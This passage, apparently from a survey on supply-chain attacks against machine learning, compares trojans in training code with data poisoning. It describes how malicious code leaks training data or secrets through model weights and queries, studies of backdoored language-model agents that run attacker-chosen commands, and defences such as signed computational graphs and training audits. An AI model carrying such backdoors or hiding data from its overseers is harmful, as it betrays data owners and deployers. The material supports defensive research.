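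Each answer from a model with c classes can reveal at most log₂ c bits, which is one bit for a classifier that labels faces as male or female. The researchers stored each 50-by-50 greyscale photograph at 4 bits per pixel, so each photograph needed 2,500 × 4 = 10,000 extra training examples. With 170,000 extra examples, the attacker could recover 17 recognisable faces, and the model's accuracy fell from 97.44% to 96.94%.

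The method also worked on text. An attacker who knew the vocabulary of the training data recovered the first 100 words of 26 documents from a newsgroup classifier without error, and the classifier's accuracy barely changed. When the attacker used a public word list instead, 94% of the recovered words appeared in the original documents, and accuracy fell by 1.27 points.

The next table compares the methods on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The error is the average difference per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. The number of images for the low-bit method is an estimate from the number of bits the model held.

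| Where the code stores the data | Access the attacker needs | Images stored | Change in accuracy (points) | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 18 bits of each weight | Weights | About 1,000 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Correlation of weights with pixels | Weights | 455 | −1.80 | 29.9 |
| Signs of weights | Weights | 56 | −0.58 | 3.5 |
| Labels of 49,000 extra examples | Queries | 25 | −0.69 | 7.6 |

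Models have less spare capacity for hidden data when their task is harder. In a model that recognised 530 people, the sign method lowered accuracy by 2.63 percentage points and the extra examples lowered it by up to 3.72. These models were tiny by current standards, and in a separate test larger networks memorised the extra labels better.

The extra examples don't visibly change the distribution of the weights, but they are easy to detect in other ways. In the face classifier, they outnumbered the real photographs three to one. Counting the examples that reach the training step, or looking at a few, would reveal them. After the model's release, a log of queries would contain thousands of meaningless images.

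### Revealing who was in the training set

An attacker may only want to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, an attack called membership inference. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included also learns that the person has the disease.

Chen and Pattabiraman adapted the method of extra examples to reveal whether a record was in the training set. This takes only one extra example per record, while reconstructing a CIFAR-10 image takes about 2,000, so their attack can cover every record.

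For each training image, the malicious loss code creates a "secret sample", a random-looking image computed from a digital fingerprint of the original. The model trains on both. To test later whether an image was in the training data, the attacker computes its secret sample and sends that to the model. If the model trained on the sample, it gives the expected label with very high confidence. Otherwise, it usually doesn't. Someone without the exact image can't compute its secret sample.

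An early version of the attack detected only about 52% of training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. The random images disturbed the averages in the network's normalization layers, much as triggered images did in the ImageNet experiments. Chen and Pattabiraman therefore gave the secret samples their own normalization layers, which raised detection to 99.8% across all their settings.

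The main experiments used image classifiers trained on five datasets, with 12,500 images from each. The attack detected 99.99% of training records on average, compared with 13% for a standard attack on honestly trained models at the same false-positive rate. Accuracy fell by 0.77 points on average and by 2.92 at most.

The low false-positive rate matters because most records an attacker tests may not be in the training set. Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 records, of which 100 were used in training. With the malicious model, the attacker would identify all 100 and wrongly flag about 10 others, so 91% of the flags would be correct. With an honest model, an attacker using the standard attack would identify 13 and also wrongly flag about 10, so only 57% of the flags would be correct.

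A standard privacy audit wouldn't reveal the leak, because it queries the model with the real records, and the malicious models looked no worse than normally trained ones on that test. Someone reading the code or the computational graph could notice the additional normalization layers. The attack also nearly doubled training time, from 85 to 165 minutes. Chen and Pattabiraman describe variants that leave fewer signs.

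One suggested defence is for the owner to alter the records slightly before the malicious code receives them, so that the attacker's copies no longer produce the right secret samples. Limiting the influence of each training example on the gradient also works, but in one test it lowered accuracy by 14%.

### Secrets in fine-tuning data

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* applies the idea to language models. The attacker wants exact copies of short secrets, such as passwords and phone numbers, but doesn't know in advance what they are or where they appear. The malicious code arrives with a downloaded model and runs on an isolated machine. After training, the attacker can only query the model.

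The code searches the text passing through the model for patterns typical of secrets. It assigns each secret it finds a numbered code phrase and repeatedly trains the model to answer that phrase with the secret. The attacker later sends the model the phrases one after another. Each answer includes a check value computed from the secret, so the attacker can tell a memorised secret from a made-up one.

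In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights on three tasks. They inserted artificial secrets into public datasets until the secrets made up about 0.37% of the text, the share of private data they found in a collection of real emails. They counted a secret as recovered only if every character was correct.

| Task | Training examples | Approximate number of secrets | Secrets recovered (%) | Change in task score (%) |
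|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 6,500 | 170 | 98.38 | −1.0 |
| Answering medical questions | 12,000 | 400 | 100 | −2.4 |
| Summarising emails | 14,436 | 850 | 99.08 | −2.9 |

The attack recovered at least 98.78% of secrets from three other models with 7 or 8 billion weights. By default, the victim trained only a small set of added weights, but the attack also worked when the victim updated all the weights.

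Recovery fell sharply when there were more secrets to memorise. On the medical data, when secrets made up about 0.82% of the text, the attack recovered only 17% of them from the 3-billion-weight model and 47% from an 8-billion-weight model. The number of secrets affected recovery more than their length did.

The researchers never tested the complete attack on real secrets. They tested the search on real emails, where it found about 99% of the private details that a separate set of recognition rules had identified. The search could still miss real secrets in unfamiliar formats. But once the code has found a secret, there is no obvious reason why a real password would be harder to memorise than an artificial one.

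An owner can protect the secrets by removing them from the data before fine-tuning, whatever the model's code does. The attack itself also leaves evidence:

- Training took 13.8% longer.
- The computational graph and the size of the updates in each layer may look abnormal.
- Someone who traces by hand how data move through the model's code may find the malicious logic.
- Collecting the 850 email secrets would take nearly 900 similar queries, which the owner could notice or limit.

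Differentially private training, which caps each example's influence and adds noise, reduced recovery to zero. It also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. This protection has to run outside the attacker's code, which could otherwise switch it off.

### When an attacker needs the model as carrier

If the training machine has an open internet connection, an attacker has little reason to hide data in a model. The malicious releases of LiteLLM sent stolen credentials straight to an outside server. The CIFAR-10 training set takes up about 154 MB, which would take about two minutes to send at 10 megabits per second. By contrast, the low-bit method carried about 1 MB in its CIFAR-10 model, and the attacker had to wait for the owner to release it.

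An attacker can use the model to smuggle out training data when the owner blocks or closely monitors the network but still releases the model. Kim and colleagues give the example of secure research environments, where analysts can study sensitive records and take away approved results but can't copy the data. A reviewer there may check for files of patient records and still approve a model whose weights contain some of those records.

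Malicious training code can also leak data in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model on their own machines and send only weight updates to a central server, so that their data stay on those machines. If the server's operator supplies the malicious code, the updates can carry the data to the operator. The operator needs no further access, because the server already collects the updates.

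The attacker still needs access to the trained model, and the kind of access needed depends on the attack. GradLock fails if the attacker can only query the model, but queries are enough for the attacks by Chen and Pattabiraman and on language-model fine-tuning. None of these attacks leaks any training data to the attacker if the owner keeps the model on the isolated machine and nobody outside can query it.

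## How code trojans differ from data poisoning

Training code can copy private records into a model because it handles every record as it runs. A poisoned example can't, because it is just one more photograph or document in the dataset and affects the model only through what the untampered code does with it. But almost anyone can write a web page that ends up in a training set, while few people can change a library that other teams use for training.

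| | Trojan in training code | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Write access to code that the victim runs | A way to get examples into the training data, such as a public website |
| Knowledge needed | The task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data | The kind of data the victim collects, and sometimes nothing about the model |
| Influence on each update | Can act on every batch and react to the state of training | Acts only on batches that contain poisoned examples |
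| Range of behaviours | Backdoors, general damage and leaks of the training data | Backdoors, biased answers and general damage |
| Traces | Changed code, extra time and memory, unexpected operations in the computational graph | Poisoned examples in the stored dataset |
| Persistence | The backdoor returns after retraining unless the owner replaces the code | The backdoor returns after retraining unless the owner removes the poisoned examples |
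| Victims | Potentially everyone who trains with the affected version | Potentially everyone who trains on the affected data |

### Influence on each update

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1% of a dataset, and the training code draws random batches of 128 examples. A batch contains 1.28 poisoned examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is

$$0.99^{128} \approx 0.28$$

With data poisoning, more than a quarter of the training batches contain no poisoned examples, so those steps don't train the model towards the backdoor. Most of the other batches contain only one or two poisoned examples out of 128. A trojan in the loss code can add triggered copies of all 128 examples to every batch and set their weight in the loss.

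Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared their adaptive loss with a simpler method that puts a fixed fraction of triggered inputs into the training batches. They report that the adaptive loss beat every fixed fraction on the two-digit reader that learns to add or multiply the digits.

This experiment is weaker evidence for code attacks over data poisoning than it seems, because malicious code could use either method. It mainly shows that it helps to balance the two tasks well. It also shows that the labels of poisoned examples can depend on the input, since the attacker can label each triggered image with the sum or product of its digits. The same paper's comparison of attack types marks earlier data poisoning as incapable of complex behaviour, but that seems to be because those attacks hadn't tried it.

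Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test of gradient shaping, which caps gradients and adds noise, is more informative. They fine-tuned their ImageNet classifier with the length of each example's gradient capped at 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. This defended against poisoning of 1% of the data but not against the loss attack, which still worked on 99.15% of triggered images. The defence also seems to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, which was 66%, about three points lower than before fine-tuning.

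Gradient shaping relies on poisoned examples being rare. If a batch has only one or two, capping their gradients lets the ordinary examples outweigh them. But the altered loss adds a backdoor term to the whole batch, so every gradient still pushes partly towards the backdoor after capping.

The two attacks also differed in how many inputs they altered, so the test doesn't show how the defence would cope with a dataset in which the attacker had poisoned 30% of the images. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also describe a faster version of their attack that replaces half the inputs in 10% of the batches, or about 5% of all inputs. They expect gradient shaping to work better against that version, which would remove some of the code trojan's advantage over poisoned data.

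### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker may need only 250 poisoned documents to attack a large language model. Poisoning 1% of the training data would take far more. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens, and 1% of that is about 1.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each, which would be impractical for most attackers to poison.

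The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study together. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean data. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the poisoned text made up only 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable.

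Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

This weakens the argument from influence, because the 13-billion-weight model learned the backdoor even though nearly every batch in its training run must have been free of poison. A code trojan can act on every batch, which is an advantage against defences such as gradient shaping, but an attacker may not need that ability to plant a simple backdoor.

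Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

#### Tests with more harmful behaviour

Later work on AI agents suggests that 250 is not a general threshold. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker chose.

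With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived post-training. In the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, the more effective of two triggers worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and in about half of all single attempts. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs, which covered three model sizes. In another run, with 2,500 poisoned documents, it worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts.

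Hu and colleagues' results also raise doubts about whether a fixed number of poisoned documents has a fixed effect. They used 50,000 documents with the less effective trigger in models of three sizes, each trained on more clean data than the last. In the finished agents, the trigger worked on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain the differences.

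*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning instead. Its backdoored agent does what the user asks but also takes a hidden harmful action when a certain condition holds. Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples predicted success better than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues had found. But the attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it succeeded often only at about 1,000. The number an attacker needs probably depends on the behaviour, and gibberish may be among the easiest to teach.

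### Getting examples into the training data

Data poisoning requires no write access to anyone's code. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' threat model doesn't know the model's architecture, the rest of its training data or how the developer will deploy it. A blind code attacker needs to know more than this, at least the task and the likely architectures.

An attacker still has to get the poisoned documents past the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this with comments on public websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. When they simulated adding comments to those pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of a typical training pipeline. The overall chance for a random page is

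$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comment sections, so the number of comments is smaller than the headline figure suggests. On the other hand, the estimate counts every page with comments as open to the attacker. Moderators and spam filters would raise the number.

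It's also unclear whether 250 comments would be enough. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over another. The models picked up the bias, but it shrank after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one about 11 times larger kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more likely to keep the backdoor. The two groups trained their models to learn different behaviours, so we can't tell from their results what would happen in a much larger model.

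Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for data poisoning attackers was already getting their material into the training set, not the number of examples required. The comparable obstacle for code poisoning is getting write access to the code.

### Fixed examples and adaptive code

An attacker can no longer adjust a poisoned document after a developer has collected it, and the attack's success can depend heavily on chance. For Hu and colleagues' middle-sized model, the final success rate on prompts with the more effective trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs that differed only in their random seed. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs with the same amounts of data.

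A code trojan can respond to how training is going, which should make it more dependable than data poisoning. However, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report single figures for their main attacks, not ranges across random seeds, so their results don't show how much this helps.

Malicious code can also use the owner's private data to plant a backdoor. For the backdoor that identifies people in photographs, the code can use the owner's own photographs, whereas a data poisoner would have to supply labelled photographs of the same people.

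Code trojans and data poisoning differ less in their triggers. Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that a user might mention in a normal request. So a data poisoner, like whoever wrote the film-review backdoor, doesn't always need access to the model's inputs.

### Cleaning and retraining

Suppose a company trains an image classifier on 50,000 of its own photographs. A tester discovers that the model labels any image with a small yellow square in the corner as a bicycle. The staff suspect poisoned data, so they remove 40 photographs that contain something similar and retrain the model from random weights with the same software.

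If the attacker poisoned only those 40 photographs, the new model won't have the backdoor. But if the attacker changed the loss code, the 40 photographs were probably harmless. The code adds the yellow square to copies of the remaining photographs during training, so the new model again labels the triggered images as bicycles. The staff may conclude that they missed some poisoned photographs and waste more time searching a clean dataset.

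Some backdoor detectors compare a suspect model with models trained on data known to be clean. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this doesn't help if the same malicious code trains the comparison models, because the code gives them the backdoor too.

The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. If the attacker poisoned the data, the company could replace every library with a verified copy, and the honest code would learn the backdoor from the photographs again. Changing the data and the code separately can identify the source:

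| How the owner retrains | If the attacker poisoned the data | If the attacker changed the code |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data, same code | Backdoor disappears | Backdoor returns |
| Same data, clean code | Backdoor returns | Backdoor disappears |
| Cleaned data, clean code | Backdoor disappears | Backdoor disappears |

These outcomes assume that the owner removes all the poison and starts from random weights. If the backdoor survives the last combination, the staff may have missed something, or the cause may be the network's architecture or compiler. If the owner starts from a downloaded model instead, its weights may already contain the backdoor.

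Repeated retraining is affordable for a small classifier but not for a large language model. Graf and colleagues note that removing the effects of poisoned pretraining data may require retraining the model from scratch. The poison is also hard to find. It made up about one token in 620,000 of the 13-billion-weight model's training data, and the poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' more effective design read like ordinary technical writing.

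The owner can replace a malicious package within minutes of identifying it, but any model trained with it still needs attention. Further training on clean data might weaken the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues observed, but the same training would probably strengthen the backdoor if the malicious code were still installed.

Finding an attack after training also depends on what the owner kept from the original run. Anthropic calls data poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the dataset and the model. The author of a code trojan must also commit to the code in advance, but the owner can inspect it later only if a copy still exists. A team that archives its datasets but not the exact versions of its packages may be able to find poisoned examples years later but have no record of the code that trained the model.

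### Number of victims

Gao and colleagues' claim that code poisoning can reach the most victims is less convincing for language models, whose developers often share data sources. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies all of the documents in the training corpora DCLM and FineWeb and 97% of those in Dolma 3. A poisoned page in that archive could reach every developer who uses it, though they filter the data differently. PyPI blocked each hijacked LiteLLM release within two hours, but deleting a poisoned comment from a website doesn't remove it from copies of the page that developers have already collected.

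### Cases on the boundary

The loss attack and Entezami and Naseh's label-swapping platform both train the model on poisoned examples, although the owner supplied clean ones. Such an attack is code poisoning if the owner could get a clean model by replacing the code and training on the same stored data.

Some attacks need both trojaned code and poisoned data. Rahaman and colleagues' runtime extension strengthens a backdoor planted by a few marked images, so the owner could defeat the attack by removing either the extension or the images. The images might still have a weak effect without the extension.

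Weight poisoning is different because the victim receives a finished model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes a downloadable language model that is safe to load but harmful to run as an agent. The malicious behaviour is in the model's weights, and its file contains no malicious code for a scanner to detect.

The attacker in Pallakonda and colleagues' study also publishes a finished model, after using poisoned training examples to create the backdoor. The victim never sees those examples or the training code, so for them the effect is the same as weight poisoning, even though nobody edited the weights by hand. The victim can remove the backdoor by discarding the downloaded weights, but not by cleaning their own data and libraries.

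The victim can also watch what the agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It caught every malicious action in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. All the malicious actions were copies of a single command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other attacks.

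## Detecting and preventing trojans in training code

An owner can find a trojan in training code before training starts, because the malicious instructions have to be in some file that a person can read. A person can't read a backdoor in a finished model this way. Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations can often audit open-source software but may be unable to find a vulnerability encoded in a model's weights. Many tools for checking models are also meant for teams that suspect their data or their supplier, so a team that trusts both has little reason to run them.

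### Reading the code

According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, manual review was the only defence against malicious code in open-source machine-learning frameworks in 2020. The amount of code makes thorough review unlikely. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) reports that Google's engineers cut the code of Google Translate from 500,000 lines to 500 by building on shared resources. One of those resources, the TensorFlow framework, has 2.5 million lines. Reading all 500 lines would cover about 0.02% of the combined code.

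Installing a framework also installs the packages it depends on. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) counts 305 direct and indirect dependencies for the transformers library, compared with 14 for requests, a popular package for fetching web pages.

Reviewers can miss malicious code even when they read it. Lohn describes an attack on the technology company Juniper Networks, in which someone added a secret password to the company's software. The password resembled ordinary debugging code, and nobody noticed it for two years. The attackers also changed how the software generated a random number, which let them decrypt sensitive traffic.

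A loss function can be compromised even if the file that defines it is clean. Python packages share one memory space, so any package that a training program loads can replace another package's functions while the program runs. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz recommend analysing the source of every dependency for code that does this. Packages rarely modify one another, so any match deserves review by someone who understands both security and machine learning.

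Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, would give more assurance than reading the code. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that training code might benefit from verification techniques used in cryptography, but the randomness of training makes them harder to apply. They add that formal methods cost so much that industries mainly use them where regulations require them.

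### What developers discuss

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz also measured how aware developers are of supply-chain attacks. They collected 549,635 issues and pull requests (bug reports, suggestions and proposed code changes) from the 50 most popular deep-learning projects on GitHub as of 31 October 2024. One language model flagged anything that might concern a known safeguard, and a stronger one identified which safeguards people had discussed. Two researchers read a sample of 200 pull requests to check the method. The method found 97.8% of the relevant pull requests, and 78.9% of those it flagged were relevant.

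| Project | Issues and pull requests | Share that discuss safeguards (%) | Closed security pull requests that maintainers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Lightning | 17,225 | 4.31 | 88.5 |
| transformers | 28,867 | 3.06 | 84.2 |
| TensorFlow | 60,711 | 1.83 | 80.5 |
| PyTorch | 119,366 | 1.40 | 64.2 |
| Keras | 18,293 | 0.87 | 60.0 |

The basic frameworks generally discussed safeguards less often than the projects built on them, although a trojan in a framework would reach more people. A similar analysis of 50 popular Linux projects gave about the same range of percentages, so machine-learning developers don't seem unusually careless. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz argue that these developers need to do better than average, because their models can be attacked in additional ways.

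These percentages are only a rough guide to awareness. The highest, 14%, comes from a beginners' course with only 279 issues and pull requests. When the researchers read the discussions, they found that most were about keeping software working rather than stopping attackers. In 21 projects, developers discussed version pinning at least 10 times, often because they wanted reproducible results. They discussed isolating code that often in only six projects, and a formal vetting process in two. No project had 10 discussions about registering package names before an attacker can, which was PyTorch's remedy after the torchtriton attack.

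Maintainers can also disagree about how useful a safeguard is. PyTorch's maintainers rejected two proposals to remove optional dependencies, although a contributor argued that removing them would reduce the risk of a supply-chain attack. One maintainer doubted the change would help much, partly because many users needed the package anyway.

### Testing the value of the loss

In 2020, the tests in fairseq, transformers and fast.ai checked only the shape of the loss, and the altered loss function passes such a test because it also returns a single number. The analysis of GitHub discussions covers general safeguards for open-source software, so it doesn't show whether these libraries have since started testing the loss's value.

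A value test runs the loss function on a fixed batch with fixed weights and compares the result with a known answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that GPU results vary with the hardware and with randomness in the operating system, which makes exact tests difficult, but a test can allow for small differences. The gap between 0.22 and 3.57 in the dog-and-hen example is much larger than rounding would normally produce.

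A test before training can still miss the attack, because the malicious code may wait until the loss has fallen below a threshold. The owner can deal with this by recomputing the loss for randomly chosen batches during the real run, using a separate program and the stored labels. If the program checks a share q of the batches and the attack affects k of them, the chance of checking at least one affected batch is

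$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

One of the measured ImageNet attacks was active for only the last 1,000 of 1.8 million batches. Checking one batch in 200 at random would give a 99.3% chance of including at least one of those 1,000.

### The trusted computational graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov themselves propose checking the computational graph. Without the attack, an image classifier's graph leads from the images through the network to one loss. The altered loss function also sends copies of the images with the trigger added through the network, so the graph contains a second pass through the layers, a second loss and a sum of the two losses.

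The defence has three steps:

1. An expert builds the graph from trusted code and checks it.
2. The publisher signs the graph and releases it with the model's code.
3. At every training step, the owner's software compares the graph behind the current loss with the signed copy. The two must match exactly.

The comparison has to cover every step because a backdoor can be effective even if the attack runs in only some of them. It also has to cover the whole graph, because malicious code can calculate a loss without calling the library's standard function. Counting loss functions could miss that calculation, but the additional pass through the network would still appear in the graph.

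Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype for viewing and comparing graphs, and illustrated the difference with their one-pixel attack on ResNet18. They give no error rates for the defence. A network that legitimately performs different operations on different batches would probably need several approved graphs to avoid false alarms.

The defence assumes that the attacker can neither reach the optimizer nor tamper with the trusted graph. A signature protects the stored graph, but the program that compares the graphs may run in the same memory as the suspect code. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz consider integrity checks on loaded packages infeasible in Python because a compromised package in the same memory could overwrite both the checking function and the trusted value it uses. A separate process could inspect the memory from outside, but they think this would be too complicated.

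#### Changes that leave the graph intact

The graph records which operations the model performs, but an attacker can often do harm by changing the numbers that pass through them. Several of the attacks in earlier sections should therefore leave it unchanged:

- A harmful data order puts different examples through the same operations.
- A malicious dropout layer can perform its usual operation on units that the attacker chose.
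- Augmentation code and label-swapping software act before the batch reaches the model.
- A malicious compiler acts after training has finished.
- A runtime extension can alter gradients without adding an operation to the recorded graph.

An architectural backdoor appears in the graph, but the comparison exposes it only if the expert built the signed copy from a clean definition of the network. The loss terms that Song and colleagues used to hide data in weights should also show up, because they add calculations that an untampered loss doesn't contain.

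### Repeating the training

An owner can detect changes that the graph doesn't record by rerunning some of the training steps and comparing the results with the original ones. This requires a record of the starting weights, the random seeds, the order of the data and the exact version of every package.

Repeating a training run with the same software would prove little, because a compromised library given the same seed tampers with both runs in the same way, so the results can match perfectly. The second run needs to use software from a different source, ideally written and built by different people, much like the check for Thompson's attack that uses two compilers. Even separately written programs may share a trojan if both depend on the same numerical library.

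Comparing the gradients that both programs compute from the same weights and batch is a better test than comparing the accuracy of the two finished models, because a successful backdoor barely changes accuracy. In the one-weight model from the first section, the clean and tampered losses were equal, but the gradients had opposite signs.

### The cost of verifying a training run

Repeating a whole run doubles the computation, so recent systems repeat only a sample of it. These systems were designed mainly for cases where one party doubts another's account of how it trained a model.

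*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where an owner hires a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider saves the state of training at regular intervals and commits to those records before learning which intervals a committee of auditors will repeat. The auditors compare gradients but can't require an exact match, because rounding differs between GPUs. Su and colleagues therefore measured how much honest runs differ across 10 GPUs, and the auditors reject only larger differences.

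In tests on language, image and diffusion models, none of the attacks succeeded. With fixed training settings, the system wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. The audit increased computation by 14.3%, excluding the computation needed to measure the honest differences. The system relies on a majority of the auditors being honest, and it doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's internal state.

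In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the training system keep a signed record of every update. Each entry contains compact fingerprints of the batch, the optimizer's state, and the weights before and after the update. During training, the system repeats about 1% of the updates and checks them against the procedure the trainer declared. For a language model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

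By the earlier formula, checking 1% of updates has more than a 99.99% chance of including at least one of 1,000 altered updates. If the attacker alters only 10, the chance falls to about 10%. Ten malicious batches were enough for the AugMix attack, so a short attack could easily go unchecked. The practical version of Liu and Sharma's system also relies on the trainer being unable to forge or modify the program that signs the record.

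Neither system would expose a trojan inside the declared procedure. If an owner unknowingly specifies a compromised loss function, the auditors repeat the same malicious calculation and their results match. The record could still help because it identifies the compiled update program by its hash, a short value that changes if the program changes. An owner could compare that hash with one from a trusted build, or use it years later to find out which code trained a model.

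#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data used in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an output and proofs that each training step used the promised data and weights. Some proofs establish only a property of the training, such as that the code limited the size of each example's gradient and added noise. Such a proof could show that code designed to leak secrets from fine-tuning data had left this protection on.

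Training is much harder to prove than the use of a finished model. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* attributes this to the length of training, its use of randomness, and the need to carry information from one step to the next. It describes work on proofs of training as still at the early prototype stage.

Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million weights. At one second each, the 1.8 million updates in the ImageNet run would take about three weeks to prove. The proofs would show only that the declared program had run, not whether it contained a trojan.

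### Packages, builds and signatures

A team can stop many attacks by controlling which code reaches the training machine. It can pin every package and record the hash of each file, so that the installer rejects a substitute with the same name and version number. Pinning also preserves a malicious version if the team chose one, so somebody should review each package before pinning it.

Isolation limits what malicious code can reach. Giving each build step only the passwords it needs, for example, would have kept LiteLLM's publishing passwords from the compromised scanner in March. Disconnecting a training machine from the internet also makes data harder to steal, but a malicious loss function can still plant a backdoor in the model.

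Restricting write access makes it harder to insert a trojan. Requiring a second person to approve each change helps only if an attacker can't act as both people. In LiteLLM's October attack, the attacker did so using two engineers' stolen tokens.

Lohn proposes that the US government evaluate the most important machine-learning resources and distribute them from a trusted source. This would spare every team from reviewing the same code. But it would give attackers one very valuable target, and the reviewers would have to keep up with frequent new releases.

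#### What a signature proves

Software publishers increasingly sign their releases. *Sentry* (2025) describes how they can sign machine-learning files with Sigstore, a framework for signing software. The publisher signs a statement that lists each file and its hash, and anyone can verify it using a public log.

Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a signature proves who published a file but not how they made it. A dishonest publisher can validly sign a backdoored model. A bill of materials, which lists a model's components, can help an owner find every model that depended on a compromised package, but only after somebody has discovered the compromise.

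Reproducible builds provide stronger evidence because other people can compile the same source and check that they get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a widely used operating system, pass such a test. The test would expose malicious code that an attacker added during compilation, provided that the people repeating the build used a clean compiler.

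Models are well behind ordinary software in reproducibility. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized language models, which store weights with fewer bits so that people can run them on their own computers. None recorded the full environment in which the publisher had made the files, so nobody could reproduce them from the published information alone.

The missing details seem to be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. After Liu and Tsai supplied two of these details for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on a common type of processor. Training would be much harder to reproduce, since it involves many more steps than quantization. An exact match gives no protection against a backdoor already in the original weights.

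Signing also has practical drawbacks. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that current systems must measure an entire model again even if fine-tuning changed only a few of its weights. The 2025 paper also lists attacks through a model's software dependencies as a threat that current supply-chain security fails to address.

### Inspecting the finished model

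Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that their loss attack defeated three families of defence (input perturbation, anomaly detection and gradient shaping) and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in each case.

Other tests of finished models depend on assumptions that may not hold. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers designed most of them for one type of image classifier and for triggers with a fixed pattern. Methods that try to reconstruct the trigger often assume that it is always in the same place, but a name in a film review can appear anywhere in the text. Another approach is to train a separate model to recognise backdoored ones, but this requires thousands of example models, which the owner would first have to train with clean code.

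Vassilev and colleagues also cite the more basic difficulty that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. A model that always responds to a certain mark may have learned something true about the photographs, and the test can't show whether the owner wanted that response.

#### Certified defences

Randomised smoothing can provide certified robustness, which blocks any trigger that is a small enough change to the input. The guarantee doesn't cover a toy placed in the scene or a name that a reviewer wrote, because neither is a small change.

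It also depends on how the certificate measures a change. Suppose each colour value in an image runs from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1, so the distance between the two images is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.73$$

The certificate in the earlier randomised smoothing example covered distances only up to 0.32, so it wouldn't rule out this trigger. A certificate that limits the number of changed pixels could rule it out. The owner can't demand protection against every small change, because some should alter the answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of a line across the top of a handwritten 1.

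Some certified defences against data poisoning divide the training set into separate parts, train a model on each and combine the models' predictions. A few poisoned examples can then influence only a few of the models. A trojan in the training code would affect every model, so the defence's guarantee wouldn't apply.

#### What the undetectability theorems rule out

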